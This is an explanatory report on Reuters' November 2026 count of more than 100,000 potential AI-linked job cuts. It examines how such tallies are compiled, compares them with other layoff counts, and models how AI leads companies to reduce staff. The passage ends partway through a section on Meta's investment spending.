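# The Reuters count of more than 100,000 potential job cuts linked to AI

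## What Reuters counted in November 2026

In November 2026 the news agency Reuters counted more than 100,000 potential job cuts at companies around the world, linked to artificial intelligence (AI), automation and restructuring. Reuters builds such counts from company announcements and press reports, not payroll data, so a planned cut can be counted before anyone has lost a job. For scale, employers in the United States alone announced 75,321 job cuts that month for all reasons, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs.

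The most important word in the finding is "potential". A potential cut may be one that a company has settled on and started to send out notices for, a target for some years ahead, or a proposal that managers are still discussing. The total is therefore not the number of people dismissed.

"Linked to" is also a loose phrase, and the finding applies it to three causes: AI, automation and restructuring. AI here means software that does work such as drafting text, writing code or answering customers. Automation is wider and older, and covers any machine or program that takes over a task, including many with no AI in them. Restructuring, such as closing a unit, merging two departments or moving work to another country, need not involve technology. A plan can involve all three, but the wording doesn't require it, and the natural reading is that one was enough. On that reading, the 100,000 is a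 count of jobs in company plans where AI, or something that often goes with it, was part of the explanation, rather than a count of jobs that AI has taken over or will take over.

The November figure has to be treated as a total only, because it comes without the number of companies, the largest entries, the sectors and countries, the period covered or the method. Reuters' earlier counts can be examined in far more detail, and they give a fair idea of what goes into a figure like this one.

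### Announced cuts, reported plans and net change

An announced job cut is one that a company says it plans, whether or not anyone has left yet. Announced cuts can take years to carry out. HP Inc, the American maker of computers and printers, said in November 2025 that it expected to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by its 2028 financial year. The Japanese bank Mizuho plans up to 5,000 cuts over ten years, or about 500 a year if it spreads them evenly.

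A reported plan is a reduction that news media attribute to unnamed sources and that the company has not confirmed. In late November 2026, for instance, the German business-software company SAP was considering at least 10,000 job cuts, according to CNA's *SAP reportedly considering at least 10,000 job cuts in AI restructuring* (2026). CNA's summary begins with "If implemented". Such a plan can grow, shrink or disappear before the company comments.

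The November figure is a tally of separate company plans for AI-linked cuts, meaning cuts that the company or the press connects with AI in any way, including cuts that free up money for AI spending. AI-attributed cuts are a narrower category, in which the employer itself gives AI as the reason. That reason may not be the true one, and critics use the term "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it made mainly for other reasons.

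Attrition means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave. Net employment change is the number of people hired minus the number who left over a given period. This figure can differ greatly from the number of job cuts announced.

The firm starts the year with 10,000 staff and in January announces 1,000 job cuts. By the end of December it has removed 600 of those posts, 350 through layoffs and 250 by not replacing people who resigned or retired. It has postponed the other 400 cuts to the following year. Meanwhile it has hired 400 people for new work, some of them to run its AI systems. Another 500 people have left through ordinary turnover, and the firm has replaced them all. In total, 1,100 people have left and 900 have joined, so the firm ends the year with 9,800 staff, 200 fewer than it started with.

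This firm adds 1,000 to a tally of announcements and 350 to a count of layoffs, while employment statistics show a fall of 200. These numbers are all correct, despite the gap between the 1,000 and the 200. The 1,000 is not the number of people who have left the firm for good.

### From weak demand to AI

In late October 2025, thirteen months before the November count, Reuters was adding up job cuts with AI as only one theme among several. Its article *Global firms slash jobs amid weak sentiment, AI push* (2025) put the cuts that American companies had announced that month at more than 25,000, and those in Europe at more than 20,000. The headline lists weak sentiment before AI. Consumers had become gloomier and large companies were reining in spending, while technology companies had begun to replace jobs with automation.

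The tally depended a good deal on single companies. The Swiss food group Nestlé had announced 16,000 cuts the week before, about four fifths of the European total if that total was close to 20,000. Reuters left 48,000 cuts at the delivery company UPS out of the American total because that figure covered cuts since the beginning of 2025 and the tally was for October. Including them would have almost tripled the American total.

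A month later, Reuters was still framing job cuts around the weak economy. *FACTBOX-US companies step up job cuts amid uncertain economy* (2025) listed the year's cuts at American companies by sector and described firms saving costs in a difficult economy. A factbox is a list of facts that a news agency runs alongside its main stories. When HP announced its plan, Reuters added it to this list, next to companies such as the meat producer Tyson Foods, and noted that HP was adopting AI.

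By then, companies were becoming more willing to cite AI when explaining job cuts. Bloomberg's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025) gave two European examples. The German airline Lufthansa had told investors in late September that it would cut 4,000 administrative jobs by the end of the decade, citing increased use of AI among its reasons. Some weeks later, the Dutch bank ING said that nearly 1,000 jobs were at risk from digitalisation and AI.

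On 25 February 2026, Reuters published *Factbox-Companies cutting jobs as investments shift toward AI*, an alphabetical list of layoffs around the world since October 2025 that it regarded as linked to AI. The list ran from the Polish media group Agora, with up to 166 jobs, to the Australian software company WiseTech, with about 2,000. Its largest entry was Amazon, which had confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts on 28 January. It also included HP's plan to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs, which had appeared three months earlier in a list about an uncertain economy.

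Reuters introduced the list with two figures from other sources. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had caused 5,000 to 10,000 net job losses a month during 2025 in the US industries most exposed to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm behind the *Challenger Report*, linked AI to 7% of the layoffs that US employers planned in January. Reuters had credited the 7% to Goldman Sachs in an earlier version of the story. The Goldman estimate covers net job losses in the United States, while the list covers announcements worldwide, so neither can be used to check the other.

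The October tally and the February list measure different things, so together they don't show a rise in job cuts. The October tally covered cuts for any reason in a single month, while the February list covered five months and included only cuts linked to AI. Reuters did not list Nestlé's 16,000 cuts, although they fell within those five months. It also left out the cut of up to 14,000 corporate roles that Amazon announced on 28 October 2025, even though Amazon's next round, in January, topped the list. Lufthansa and ING are missing too, Lufthansa presumably because it announced its cuts in September, before the list begins.

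In the February list, Reuters was also most open about where each number came from. Most entries rest on the company's own statement, but five rely on unnamed sources or other news outlets. Unnamed sources had told Reuters about up to 1,800 cuts in the travel insurance division of the German insurer Allianz and about 775 at Nike. Reuters relied on Bloomberg for more than 1,000 cuts at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality device unit; on *The Australian* for 650 at the Australian telecoms company Telstra; and on the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* for 119 at the online retailer MercadoLibre. Together these five entries come to about 4,300 jobs, an eighth of the list's total, and that share soon grew.

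### The running table, March to October 2026

Reuters kept updating the list, and by 19 March it had turned the paragraphs into a table sorted from the biggest cut to the smallest. The totals below come from the job numbers in four editions. They leave out entries for which Reuters gave only a percentage or no number, and they use the stated number where Reuters wrote phrases such as "up to" or "more than". Each total is a range because HP gave a range for its planned cuts.

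| Edition | Entries | Sum of stated cuts | Largest additions since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2026 | 15 | 34,700 to 36,700 | |
| 19 March 2026 | 22 | 66,900 to 68,900 | HSBC 20,000; Mizuho up to 5,000; Block more than 4,000 |
| 21 May 2026 | 28 | 83,500 to 85,500 | Standard Chartered more than 7,000; Cisco under 4,000; Intuit about 3,000 |
| 6 October 2026 | 33 | 94,800 to 96,800 | British American Tobacco 5,500; Microsoft 4,800 |

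The total nearly doubled in the three weeks after the first list, and HSBC accounts for more than 60% of the rise. The British bank entered Reuters' *Factbox* of 19 March at the top, with 20,000 jobs, about a tenth of its workforce, and a note that it "weighs" deep cuts. The table puts these possible cuts in the same column as those at Block, the American payments company, which had announced that it would let go nearly half its staff.

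In February, readers could see whether a number came from the company, an unnamed source or another newspaper. The table that replaced that format omits the sources and gives only the company, the month, the number and a few words of explanation. Reuters also kept the heading "AI-linked global layoffs announced" above the whole table, although at least one large entry was for cuts a bank was only considering. The word "potential" in the November finding describes this mix of announced and possible cuts more accurately.

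Meta's case is similar to HSBC's, but its entry adds nothing to the total. In March Reuters reported that Meta might cut 20% or more of its staff, which the company called "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". The table has since listed the plan as "up to 20% of workforce", with no number of jobs. A fifth of Meta's 79,000 employees at the end of December 2025 would be about 15,800 people. The total leaves them out but includes all of the cut HSBC was considering, because HSBC's entry gives a number.

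The same March story gives a running total of more than 61,000 job cuts tied to AI since November 2025. This does not match the table, whose 19 March edition adds up to about 67,000 with HSBC and about 47,000 without it. Reuters seems to have kept more than one count, or to have included companies that it never put in the table. The November figure may therefore not simply be the table updated for another month, though the two are close in size and subject.

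The later editions grew more slowly. Reuters' *Factbox* of 21 May added several American software companies and Standard Chartered, another British bank, with more than 7,000 cuts over four years. The edition of 6 October, Reuters' *Factbox-Companies cutting jobs as investments shift toward AI*, covers 29 companies. Technology firms, including Amazon and Block, account for a little under half of the jobs. Five banks (HSBC, Standard Chartered, Mizuho, Danske Bank and the Norwegian DNB) account for about a third. The rest are in chemicals (Dow), tobacco, telecoms, insurance, sportswear and kitchen appliances (the French manufacturer SEB). Most of the companies are American or European, with a few from Australia and one from Japan. None is Chinese or Indian, which may reflect where companies announce such cuts publicly and where Reuters looks for them as much as where AI affects jobs.

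The HSBC and Amazon plans together make up more than a third of the October total, and the five largest plans make up more than half. The smallest plans cover a few hundred people each and hardly affect the total, however clear their connection with AI may be.

The link to AI varies a great deal from entry to entry. Reuters' note on Allianz is about AI replacing manual work, and its note on Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, gives AI adoption as the cause. Pinterest was moving resources to its AI strategy, which is a decision about spending. The notes on Microsoft and the network equipment maker Cisco do not mention AI or automation. Reuters gives the share of Cisco's workforce affected and the expected accounting charge, and lists the parts of Microsoft's business affected. Reuters may well have had good grounds in its news stories for including these two companies,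 which together account for nearly 9,000 jobs, but the table does not include those grounds.

Two even odder entries are cuts to teams that build AI. Meta cut around 600 positions in its Superintelligence Labs, and Amazon cut an unstated number in its AGI group (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most kinds of thinking). These cuts are linked to AI in the sense that the people who lost their jobs had been working on it, but most readers who hear of AI-linked layoffs will picture AI replacing workers.

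On 6 October the table's sum was between 3,200 and 5,200 jobs short of 100,000. If Reuters had counted Amazon's cut of October 2025, or converted Meta's percentage into a number of jobs, the sum would have passed 100,000 by a wide margin. Adding SAP's reported 10,000 would also have been enough, though no evidence links that plan to the November total. If Reuters had left out HSBC until the bank made a decision, the October sum would have been about 75,000 to 77,000.

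## How company plans are added up, and what other counts find

Adding up job-cut plans means turning company statements into whole numbers. This is seldom easy, because companies announce ranges and percentages, set deadlines years ahead and give several reasons at once. Two plans that became public within a week of each other in November 2026 raise most of these difficulties. One came from Procter & Gamble (P&G), the American maker of detergents, nappies and toothpaste. The press reported the other, which concerned SAP.

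### Procter & Gamble's 20% to 30%

On 19 November P&G told investors that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs (manufacturing and logistics) by 2030. According to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), the cuts include contractors and are part of a continuing effort to lower supply-chain costs. The company is also automating more of the work, and it expects productivity savings of $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, partly from a smaller workforce.

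A percentage cut can be added to a tally of jobs only after it is multiplied by a number of staff. trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA, cites an earlier filing in which P&G put the number of employees in the areas concerned at 52,000, spread over 35 countries. The planned cut of 20% to 30% would therefore mean between 10,400 and 15,600 jobs. The difference of 5,200 is larger than Microsoft's entire entry in Reuters' October table.

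A tally can use the low end, which is the least the company has said it will cut, or the high end, as newspapers do when they write "up to". The midpoint would be 13,000. Keeping both ends, as Reuters did for HP, is more informative but makes the total a range too. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm behind the monthly US count, records "the announced figure" for ranges and multi-year plans, according to a note in its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). Since a range has two announced figures, this rule doesn't settle which one to use.

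Contractors make the number even less certain. The 52,000 are all employees, while P&G's planned cuts also cover contractors. If the company includes contractors in the base, the cuts could exceed 15,600. But fewer P&G employees might then lose their jobs, because the company could meet part of the target by ending contracts, and some of the contractors would move on to other clients.

The cuts are due by the end of 2030, which works out to between 2,600 and 3,900 a year if they are spread evenly over four years, and resignations and retirements may cover some of them. Tallies normally count the full number in the month of the announcement. CME Group (2026), an American exchange operator, advises caution with Challenger's series because it does not separate cuts due soon from those due much later. CME Group (2025) also pointed out that announced cuts can include vacant posts and abandoned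 hiring plans, and that some never happen because circumstances change.

A week after the announcement, *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements* (Puri, 2026) listed 7,000 cuts at P&G, which is outside the range. That is 13% of 52,000, so the figure probably uses a different base or refers to a different P&G plan. P&G made up 91% of the list's total of 7,656.

### SAP's unconfirmed 10,000

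SAP's plan became public on 26 November, when the press reported that the company was considering at least 10,000 job cuts, about 9% of its staff. CNA noted that this would be its second major round of layoffs in about two years.

Someone counting job cuts could leave the plan out until SAP confirms it, include it in full, or list it separately from confirmed plans. Leaving it out undercounts the cuts if SAP goes ahead, and including it overcounts them if SAP doesn't. An overcount is harder to correct, since companies rarely announce that they have decided against cuts. HSBC's possible 20,000 cuts stayed in Reuters' table for more than six months.

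"At least 10,000" also sets a minimum but no maximum. If SAP later announces 12,000, that figure has to replace the old one in the tally, but someone adding up the news month by month could easily count both and get 22,000. Jobs could also be counted twice if the new plan includes posts that SAP had already marked for removal in its earlier round.

The connection with AI is also uncertain. CNA calls the plan an AI restructuring in its headline, so the cut is AI-linked but not yet AI-attributed.

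### Repeated rounds and mixed reasons

Amazon announced two rounds of cuts, in October 2025 and January 2026, and Reuters listed only the second. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a web page updated through 2026, gives Amazon a single entry of 30,000 and splits it between the two years in its annual totals. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts at technology companies, counted 17,267 cuts at Amazon for 2026, according to *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (Free Press Journal, 2026). All three methods are reasonable if the reader knows which one was used.

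Meta's cuts are harder to count. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) reported 8,000 layoffs to offset spending on AI, with perhaps another 7,000 employees moving to AI-related work. By early September, Layoffs.fyi had counted 10,400 layoffs at Meta, and the additional 2,400 may come from other rounds during the year. Adding the transfers to the 8,000 layoffs would give 15,000, close to the "up to 20% of workforce" in Reuters' table, but the transferred employees would still work for Meta.

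Lists agree most closely where a company has published one definite number. Reuters' table and Layoffs.fyi both list 4,800 cuts at Microsoft. For the software company Oracle, Layoffs.fyi listed nearly 21,000 cuts in early September, while the investment website TradingPlatforms had listed 25,254 a month earlier, according to IANS in *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026). TradingPlatforms also had to convert percentages into numbers of people, counting a 20% cut at the software company Monday.com as about 620.

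Sorting cuts by reason is also difficult. P&G named both lower costs and automation, but Challenger gives each cut only one reason. The 26 lines in its August table of reasons add up to 529,914, its total for the year to that point, so no job appears under two headings. When a company mentions AI, high costs and weak demand in one statement, somebody has to choose which reason to record.

Some of those lines are narrow. One covers a cattle shortage, with 2,500 cuts. Automation has its own line, with 1,353 cuts in eight months compared with 116,175 for AI, and so do voluntary departures in return for a payment, with 10,419. Restructuring accounts for 73,649. The lines for AI, automation and restructuring add up to about 191,000 cuts at US-based employers alone, far more than Reuters' worldwide figure of just over 100,000, even though Reuters names the same three causes. Reuters evidently counted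 only some of the world's restructurings, perhaps because it chose those connected to technology or because it looked mainly at large, well-known companies.

Challenger takes the reason for each cut from the employer's announcement, so its AI figure does not independently measure what caused the cuts, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

### A worked sum

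The sum below illustrates how much these choices matter, but it is not Reuters' own calculation. It uses the plans at P&G and SAP, along with planned cuts of 5,000 jobs at the British bank Barclays, 3,000 at the American supermarket chain Kroger and 8,000 at Meta.

| Company | Cautious count | Inclusive count |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Kroger | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Meta | 8,000 | 8,000 |
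| P&G | 10,400 | 15,600 |
| SAP | left out | 10,000 |
| Total | 26,400 | 41,600 |

The inclusive total is 58% higher than the cautious one, though both are based on the same five pieces of news. SAP accounts for about two thirds of the difference and P&G's range for the rest.

Other choices widen the gap between the inclusive and cautious totals. Using Layoffs.fyi's figure for Meta raises the inclusive total to 44,000, and using Puri's figure of 7,000 for P&G lowers the cautious total to 23,000. Counting only one year's share of P&G's plan would lower the cautious total to 18,600.

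### Three other counts

Challenger's monthly report goes back further than the other commonly used counts, with quarterly totals since 1989. Employers that are cutting staff pay the firm to help dismissed workers, a service known as outplacement. A widely quoted report on layoffs is good advertising for the firm, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care, but it also publishes figures that make the labour market look calm.

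In its latest figures, for example, US-based employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, Blumenfeld reports, 41% fewer than the 1,170,821 in the same months of 2025. Much of the fall comes from one unusual event, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort known as the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was behind 293,753 planned cuts in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). When the firm left out the government sector, the decline for January to August shrank from 41% to 15%.

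AI-attributed cuts, by contrast, rose. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the November count, gives 20,992 such cuts for the month, or 28% of the total. It gives 142,393 for the year to November, or 21%, and 214,218 since 2023, when Challenger began to track AI as a separate reason. These figures agree with Challenger's earlier reports. The firm had counted 71,825 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to the end of 2025, and adding 142,393 gives 214,218. The reported rise of 160% over the first eleven months of 2025 also matches the 54,694 that Blumenfeld gave for those months.

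Even so, the count covers only a small part of all layoffs. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Daniel Zhao, chief economist of the jobs website Glassdoor, compared the count of 71,321 for November 2025 with a federal survey that indicated roughly 1.7 million people were laid off over the same period. Zhao also saw companies moving from large single layoffs to a series of smaller ones. Companies often don't announce small rounds publicly, so a count of announcements often misses them.

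Layoffs.fyi covers technology companies worldwide and includes cuts made for any reason. Roger Lee, a start-up founder, began the site in 2020. He has also run a business that sells pay data, and the site's many visitors make it useful publicity for that business. Free Press Journal reported that the site had counted 123,305 people laid off at 289 companies by 2 September 2026, slightly more than the 122,606 at 278 companies in all of 2025. That averages a little over 400 people per company, so the count includes many firms too small to appear in a news agency's table.

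Duarte's page is a looser tracker. It is published on Programs.com, a website that promotes online degree courses, including courses in AI, so readers who fear for their jobs are possible customers. When Duarte updated the page on 2 October, its total for 2026 was 172,871 people at 37 companies, or about 4,700 per company. More than 60% of the cuts since 2024 were at companies with over 100,000 staff.

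Duarte requires a company to have directly named AI or automation as a driver of the cuts, but not every entry seems to meet this rule. The entry for ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, cites record orders from the AI boom and the finance chief's remark about making changes "at a moment of strength". Neither gives AI as a reason for cutting 1,700 jobs. Duarte also counts multi-year targets in full in the year a company announces them, yet describes the total as roles that "have already been cut".

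| Count | Publisher's business | Covers | Since | What qualifies | Latest total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger Report | Outplacement and coaching | US-based employers in all sectors | 1989; AI as a reason since 2023 | Announced cuts, with one reason each | 692,510 for January to November 2026, of which 142,393 AI-attributed | Blumenfeld; CFi.CN |
| Layoffs.fyi | Founder has also sold pay data | Technology companies worldwide | 2020 | Layoffs for any reason | 123,305 for 2026, by 2 September | Free Press Journal |
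| Programs.com | Promotion of online degrees | Mostly large companies worldwide | Cuts from 2024 on | Announcements that Duarte connects with AI or automation | 172,871 for 2026, by 2 October | Duarte |

Counts based on legal notices are much smaller. US law requires larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff, called a WARN notice, with a place and a date. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, used these notices to count more than 4,000 workers who were due to lose their jobs in December 2026. More than half of them, 2,346, worked for the ice-cream maker Dreyer's in California and Maryland, and another 875 worked for the telecoms company Comcast. P&G's plan can add to a count like this only when the company sets a date for a particular American site.

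### How much of the November AI figure is P&G

In November, Challenger's count of AI-attributed job cuts was more than sixteen times its October level, though one company may account for most of the increase. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). He names P&G and the insurer Allstate in 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

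Sector and state totals give an idea of how large P&G's entry was. Blumenfeld reports that consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger lists a cut under the location of either the layoff or the company's headquarters, so it could have recorded P&G's 35-country plan under Ohio.

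If the firm entered P&G at 15,600, the top of the range, only 190 of November's cuts remain for the rest of Ohio and 1,207 for the rest of the consumer-products sector. If it entered 10,400, the remainders are 5,390 and 6,407. Ohio averaged about 1,200 cuts a month from January to July, and the sector averaged about 2,900 a month in September and October. Subtracting those averages from the November totals leaves roughly 14,000 to 14,600 for P&G, in the upper half of its range.

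An entry at the bottom of the range would equal half of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, and one at the top would equal about three quarters. Insurance companies announced another 5,711 cuts, a record for the sector, and Illinois, where Allstate is based, also had a high total. Adding all the insurance cuts to 15,600 for P&G would give 21,311, slightly more than the whole AI figure, so P&G and Allstate could account for nearly all of the AI-attributed cuts.

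This is an inference and could be wrong, because P&G spoke of automation and costs, and Challenger has separate categories for both. If Challenger used one of those, P&G's cuts are not in the AI figure at all. But the 20,992 would then have to come from elsewhere, and technology and insurance cuts that month would supply only 12,660 even if all of them had been attributed to AI. Andy Challenger's own remarks also point to P&G, so its cuts are much more likely to be in the AI figure.

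Without P&G, the AI figure for November would be between about 5,400 and 10,600, still well above October's figure of about 1,300 but comparable to July's 10,970. The firm's total for all reasons would be 9% to 16% lower than in November 2025 instead of 6% higher. A large part of the difference would be jobs outside the United States, although many readers take the count to be about American jobs.

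P&G and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder had already helped push up the sector's total in August. If the November plan includes any jobs from P&G's August announcement, the year's total counts them twice.

### Why the totals cannot be added or ranked

The same companies appear in several counts. The latest totals from Challenger, Layoffs.fyi and Programs.com add up to nearly a million, but that sum almost certainly includes Amazon's January cut three times, and Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would cause similar overlaps. Removing the duplicates would require the full list of entries behind each total, and even then some companies would have a different number in each list.

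Ranking the counts by size does not work either. At the start of September, Layoffs.fyi had counted 123,305 technology job cuts worldwide for the year, fewer than the 155,126 that Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted at US-based technology employers alone. TradingPlatforms had reached 163,427 by 8 August, according to *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (IANS, 2026). Later headline figures were higher. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) gave 196,000 on 23 October, and *AI revolution comes at a human cost* (Sandle, 2026) gave more than 226,000 five weeks later. Challenger's technology total at the end of November was 178,450.

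The totals may differ because of what each publisher counts as a technology company, how soon it adds a plan to its list, or whether it waits for confirmation. A larger total can result from a more thorough search or looser rules about what to include.

The shares of cuts linked to AI are just as hard to compare. TradingPlatforms linked 91,215 of the 163,427 cuts it counted, or 56%, to AI, and Sandle reports almost half. Challenger's share for the year to November is 21%. The first two figures cover technology companies and include cuts where AI was one factor or where the company was paying for AI investment. Challenger covers every sector and attributes a cut to AI only when it chooses AI as the single reason, so the 21% and the 56% could both be accurate.

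Comparing a count with its own earlier editions is safer, though it can also mislead. Challenger's technology cuts were 52% higher than a year earlier at the end of August but only 16% higher at the end of November, because technology companies had announced so many cuts in autumn 2025. Duarte's annual totals rise from 42,698 in 2024 to 150,606 in 2025, but the 2024 figure covers only eight companies, and Citigroup and Dell account for three quarters of it. The page dates from December 2025, so some of the increase may reflect how much easier recent announcements were to find. Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023, so its 160% increase is better evidence that more employers were citing AI as the reason for cuts, although a few large plans such as P&G's can shift a single month's total.

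## How AI leads a company to cut jobs

An employer that blames AI for a job cut can mean several different things. AI may now be doing work that its staff used to do. The company may want to spend on computing what it now spends on wages. Its customers may have started using AI instead of buying what it sells. Or its managers may be cutting jobs now because they expect AI to do the work in a year or two. Companies often give two or more of these reasons in one announcement.

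### When AI takes over the work

A company starts by automating a single task, not a whole job. It chooses one that staff do many times a day, such as checking a claim form, and tries software on some of the cases. The software settles the simple ones and passes the rest to people. If that works, the company runs all cases through the software, which frees up staff time. It can safely cut jobs only after reorganizing the remaining work so that fewer people can do it.

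The planned cuts in Allianz's travel insurance division, which Reuters linked to AI replacing manual work, seem to follow this pattern. Travel claims suit automation because many are small and alike. When a flight is late, for instance, software can read the boarding pass, look up the arrival time, compare the delay with the policy terms and approve a payment. A dispute about a hospital stay abroad still needs a person. The evidence for Allianz is thin, though. It comes from one unnamed source and describes a plan, so it can't show how many claims AI has taken over.

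Barclays has been more open, but its case is less clear-cut. In October 2026 the bank announced about 5,000 job cuts for the year, or 5% of its workforce, while its quarterly profit rose 12% to £2.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). Losses therefore did not force the cuts. About 60% of the jobs, or some 3,000, are in support functions and include software developer roles, according to Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026), which cites the bank's quarterly results. Support functions are departments such as finance, personnel and technology, which mostly serve the rest of the bank.

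Barclays attributed the job cuts to a simpler organisation and efficiencies from AI, according to The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026). Its chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, called AI "icing on the cake" (Collins, 2026, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI*), which suggests the bank expected more from the simpler organisation than from AI. Barclays also said it wanted to lower its costs "to generate capacity for investment", a reason that concerns money rather than tasks. Chapman (2026), in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*, lists the bank among companies whose layoffs are related to heavy spending on AI.

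### How many people the remaining work needs

A short formula gives the number of people a company needs for one kind of work:

staff needed = volume of work × share left to people ÷ output per person

For example, a company might have 100 support agents who each handle 50 contacts a day (calls, emails and chats), or 5,000 in total. AI then takes over 40% of the contacts, and the agents keep working at the same speed.

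| Growth in contacts | Contacts a day | Left to people (60%) | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 25% | 6,250 | 3,750 | 75 |
| 67% | about 8,330 | about 5,000 | 100 |

To keep every agent in work, the volume of contacts has to grow by 1 ÷ (share left to people) − 1. The growth needed rises steeply as AI does more, from 25% when AI takes 20% of the contacts to 150% at 60% and 400% at 80%. Growth that protects jobs in the early years of AI may therefore be far too small later on.

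Output per person rarely stays the same. AI tends to handle the short, easy contacts first, such as password resets, and leave agents with the long ones. If the 40% that AI handles used to fill only a quarter of the agents' time, the company needs 75 agents at constant volume, not 60. But AI can also help agents with the contacts they keep, for example by drafting replies. If this raises their output by 20% and the contacts are no harder than before, 50 agents are enough.

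Lower costs can also raise the volume of work, because a cheaper service attracts more buyers. Economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand. Suppose the company sells contact handling to other firms, has no costs except its agents' pay and passes on the whole saving. AI costs it almost nothing, so its price falls by 40%. At an elasticity of 1, its clients spend the same total amount and buy 67% more contacts (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67), so the company still needs all 100 agents. At an elasticity of 0.5, volume grows by only 29% and the company needs about 77 agents. At an elasticity of 2, it needs 167.

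These assumptions are generous. If the agents' pay is only half of the company's costs, its price falls by 20% rather than 40%, and the elasticity has to be about 2.3 for all 100 agents to keep their jobs. If the company keeps part of the saving as profit, the elasticity has to be even higher.

Making customer support cheaper barely increases demand for it at an insurer or a bank. People call because a flight was late or a payment failed, and cheaper call handling doesn't make these problems more common. If support makes up 5% of the price of a policy, a 40% saving on support lowers that price by 2%, which will not bring in the 67% more customers needed to offset the saving.

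A price cut can raise demand much more where high prices have kept buyers away. Many small firms would have more contracts checked by a lawyer, or more documents translated, if it cost less. Software is another common example, since most large organisations have a long list of programs they want. But Barclays included developers among its cuts, and a company with such a list can still decide to save the money instead of building them. A single company can also grow by undercutting its competitors, which lets it keep its own agents but causes some of the competitors' agents to lose their jobs.

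Replacing workers with AI fails when the company bases its job cuts on the wrong number. A company may count 40% of contacts as handled by its chatbot because 40% of customers never reach a person, although some of them give up and call again the next day. If a quarter of the chatbot's contacts come back, people have to deal with 70% of the original volume, and a company that went from 100 agents to 60 is ten short.

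The hours AI saves can also be spread across jobs that are too different to combine, which makes it hard to cut one. If AI saves a payroll clerk, a lawyer and a buyer in a small office 40% of their time each, the savings add up to more than one full-time job, but none of the three can do the others' work. Large departments where many people do similar work, such as Barclays' support functions or a claims centre, are much easier to shrink.

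### AI and older automation

The staffing formula applies equally to factory robots, so it doesn't distinguish AI from older automation. A welding robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed, and older office software follows written rules, such as matching an invoice to an order with the same number. The AI systems behind recent announcements have instead learned from large amounts of data, and they can respond to a letter or question that nobody described to them in advance. The boundary isn't sharp, because some newer robots use AI to recognise objects.

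Robots mostly replace manual work in factories and warehouses, one site at a time, and a company has to buy, install and test each one. AI mostly affects office work. A company can give the same software to thousands of employees within weeks, and new versions can do more without new machinery. AI's mistakes are also harder to predict than a robot's, so checking its work is often part of what is left for people to do.

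Companies can also cut office staff more easily than factory workers before the technology meant to replace them is ready. A car maker is unlikely to dismiss its welders before the robots arrive, because production would stop. An office can run for months with too few people while the work piles up or gets worse.

Reuters' lists include job cuts linked to automation as well as AI. The American chemical producer Dow is cutting about 4,500 jobs, 13% of its workforce, and Reuters cites both automation and AI as the means. For Nike, Reuters mentions only automation. P&G's plan for its factories and warehouses probably relies more on machinery than on chatbots.

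### When money moves from wages to computing

A company can cut jobs because of AI even if no AI system has taken over the work of the people who leave. It first decides how much computing to buy. That spending reduces the profit and cash it can show its shareholders, so it looks for savings elsewhere, and pay is one of the largest costs it can change quickly.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, explained its 2026 job cuts largely as a way to offset its investments. In an April memo, it told employees that it would lay off 8,000 people, about 10% of its staff, on 20 May and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. Janelle Gale, its head of personnel, wrote that this would help "to offset the other investments we're making", as OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports. Six days later, finance chief Susan Li told investors that a leaner company would move faster and also help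 offset its "substantial investments", as quoted by Lair (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg Just Told 8,000 Employees Their Layoffs Are a Line Item*.

The investments are mainly capital spending, which is money for things that last several years, such as data centres and their chips. Meta's latest forecast for its 2026 capital spending, made in October, is $135 billion to $145 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

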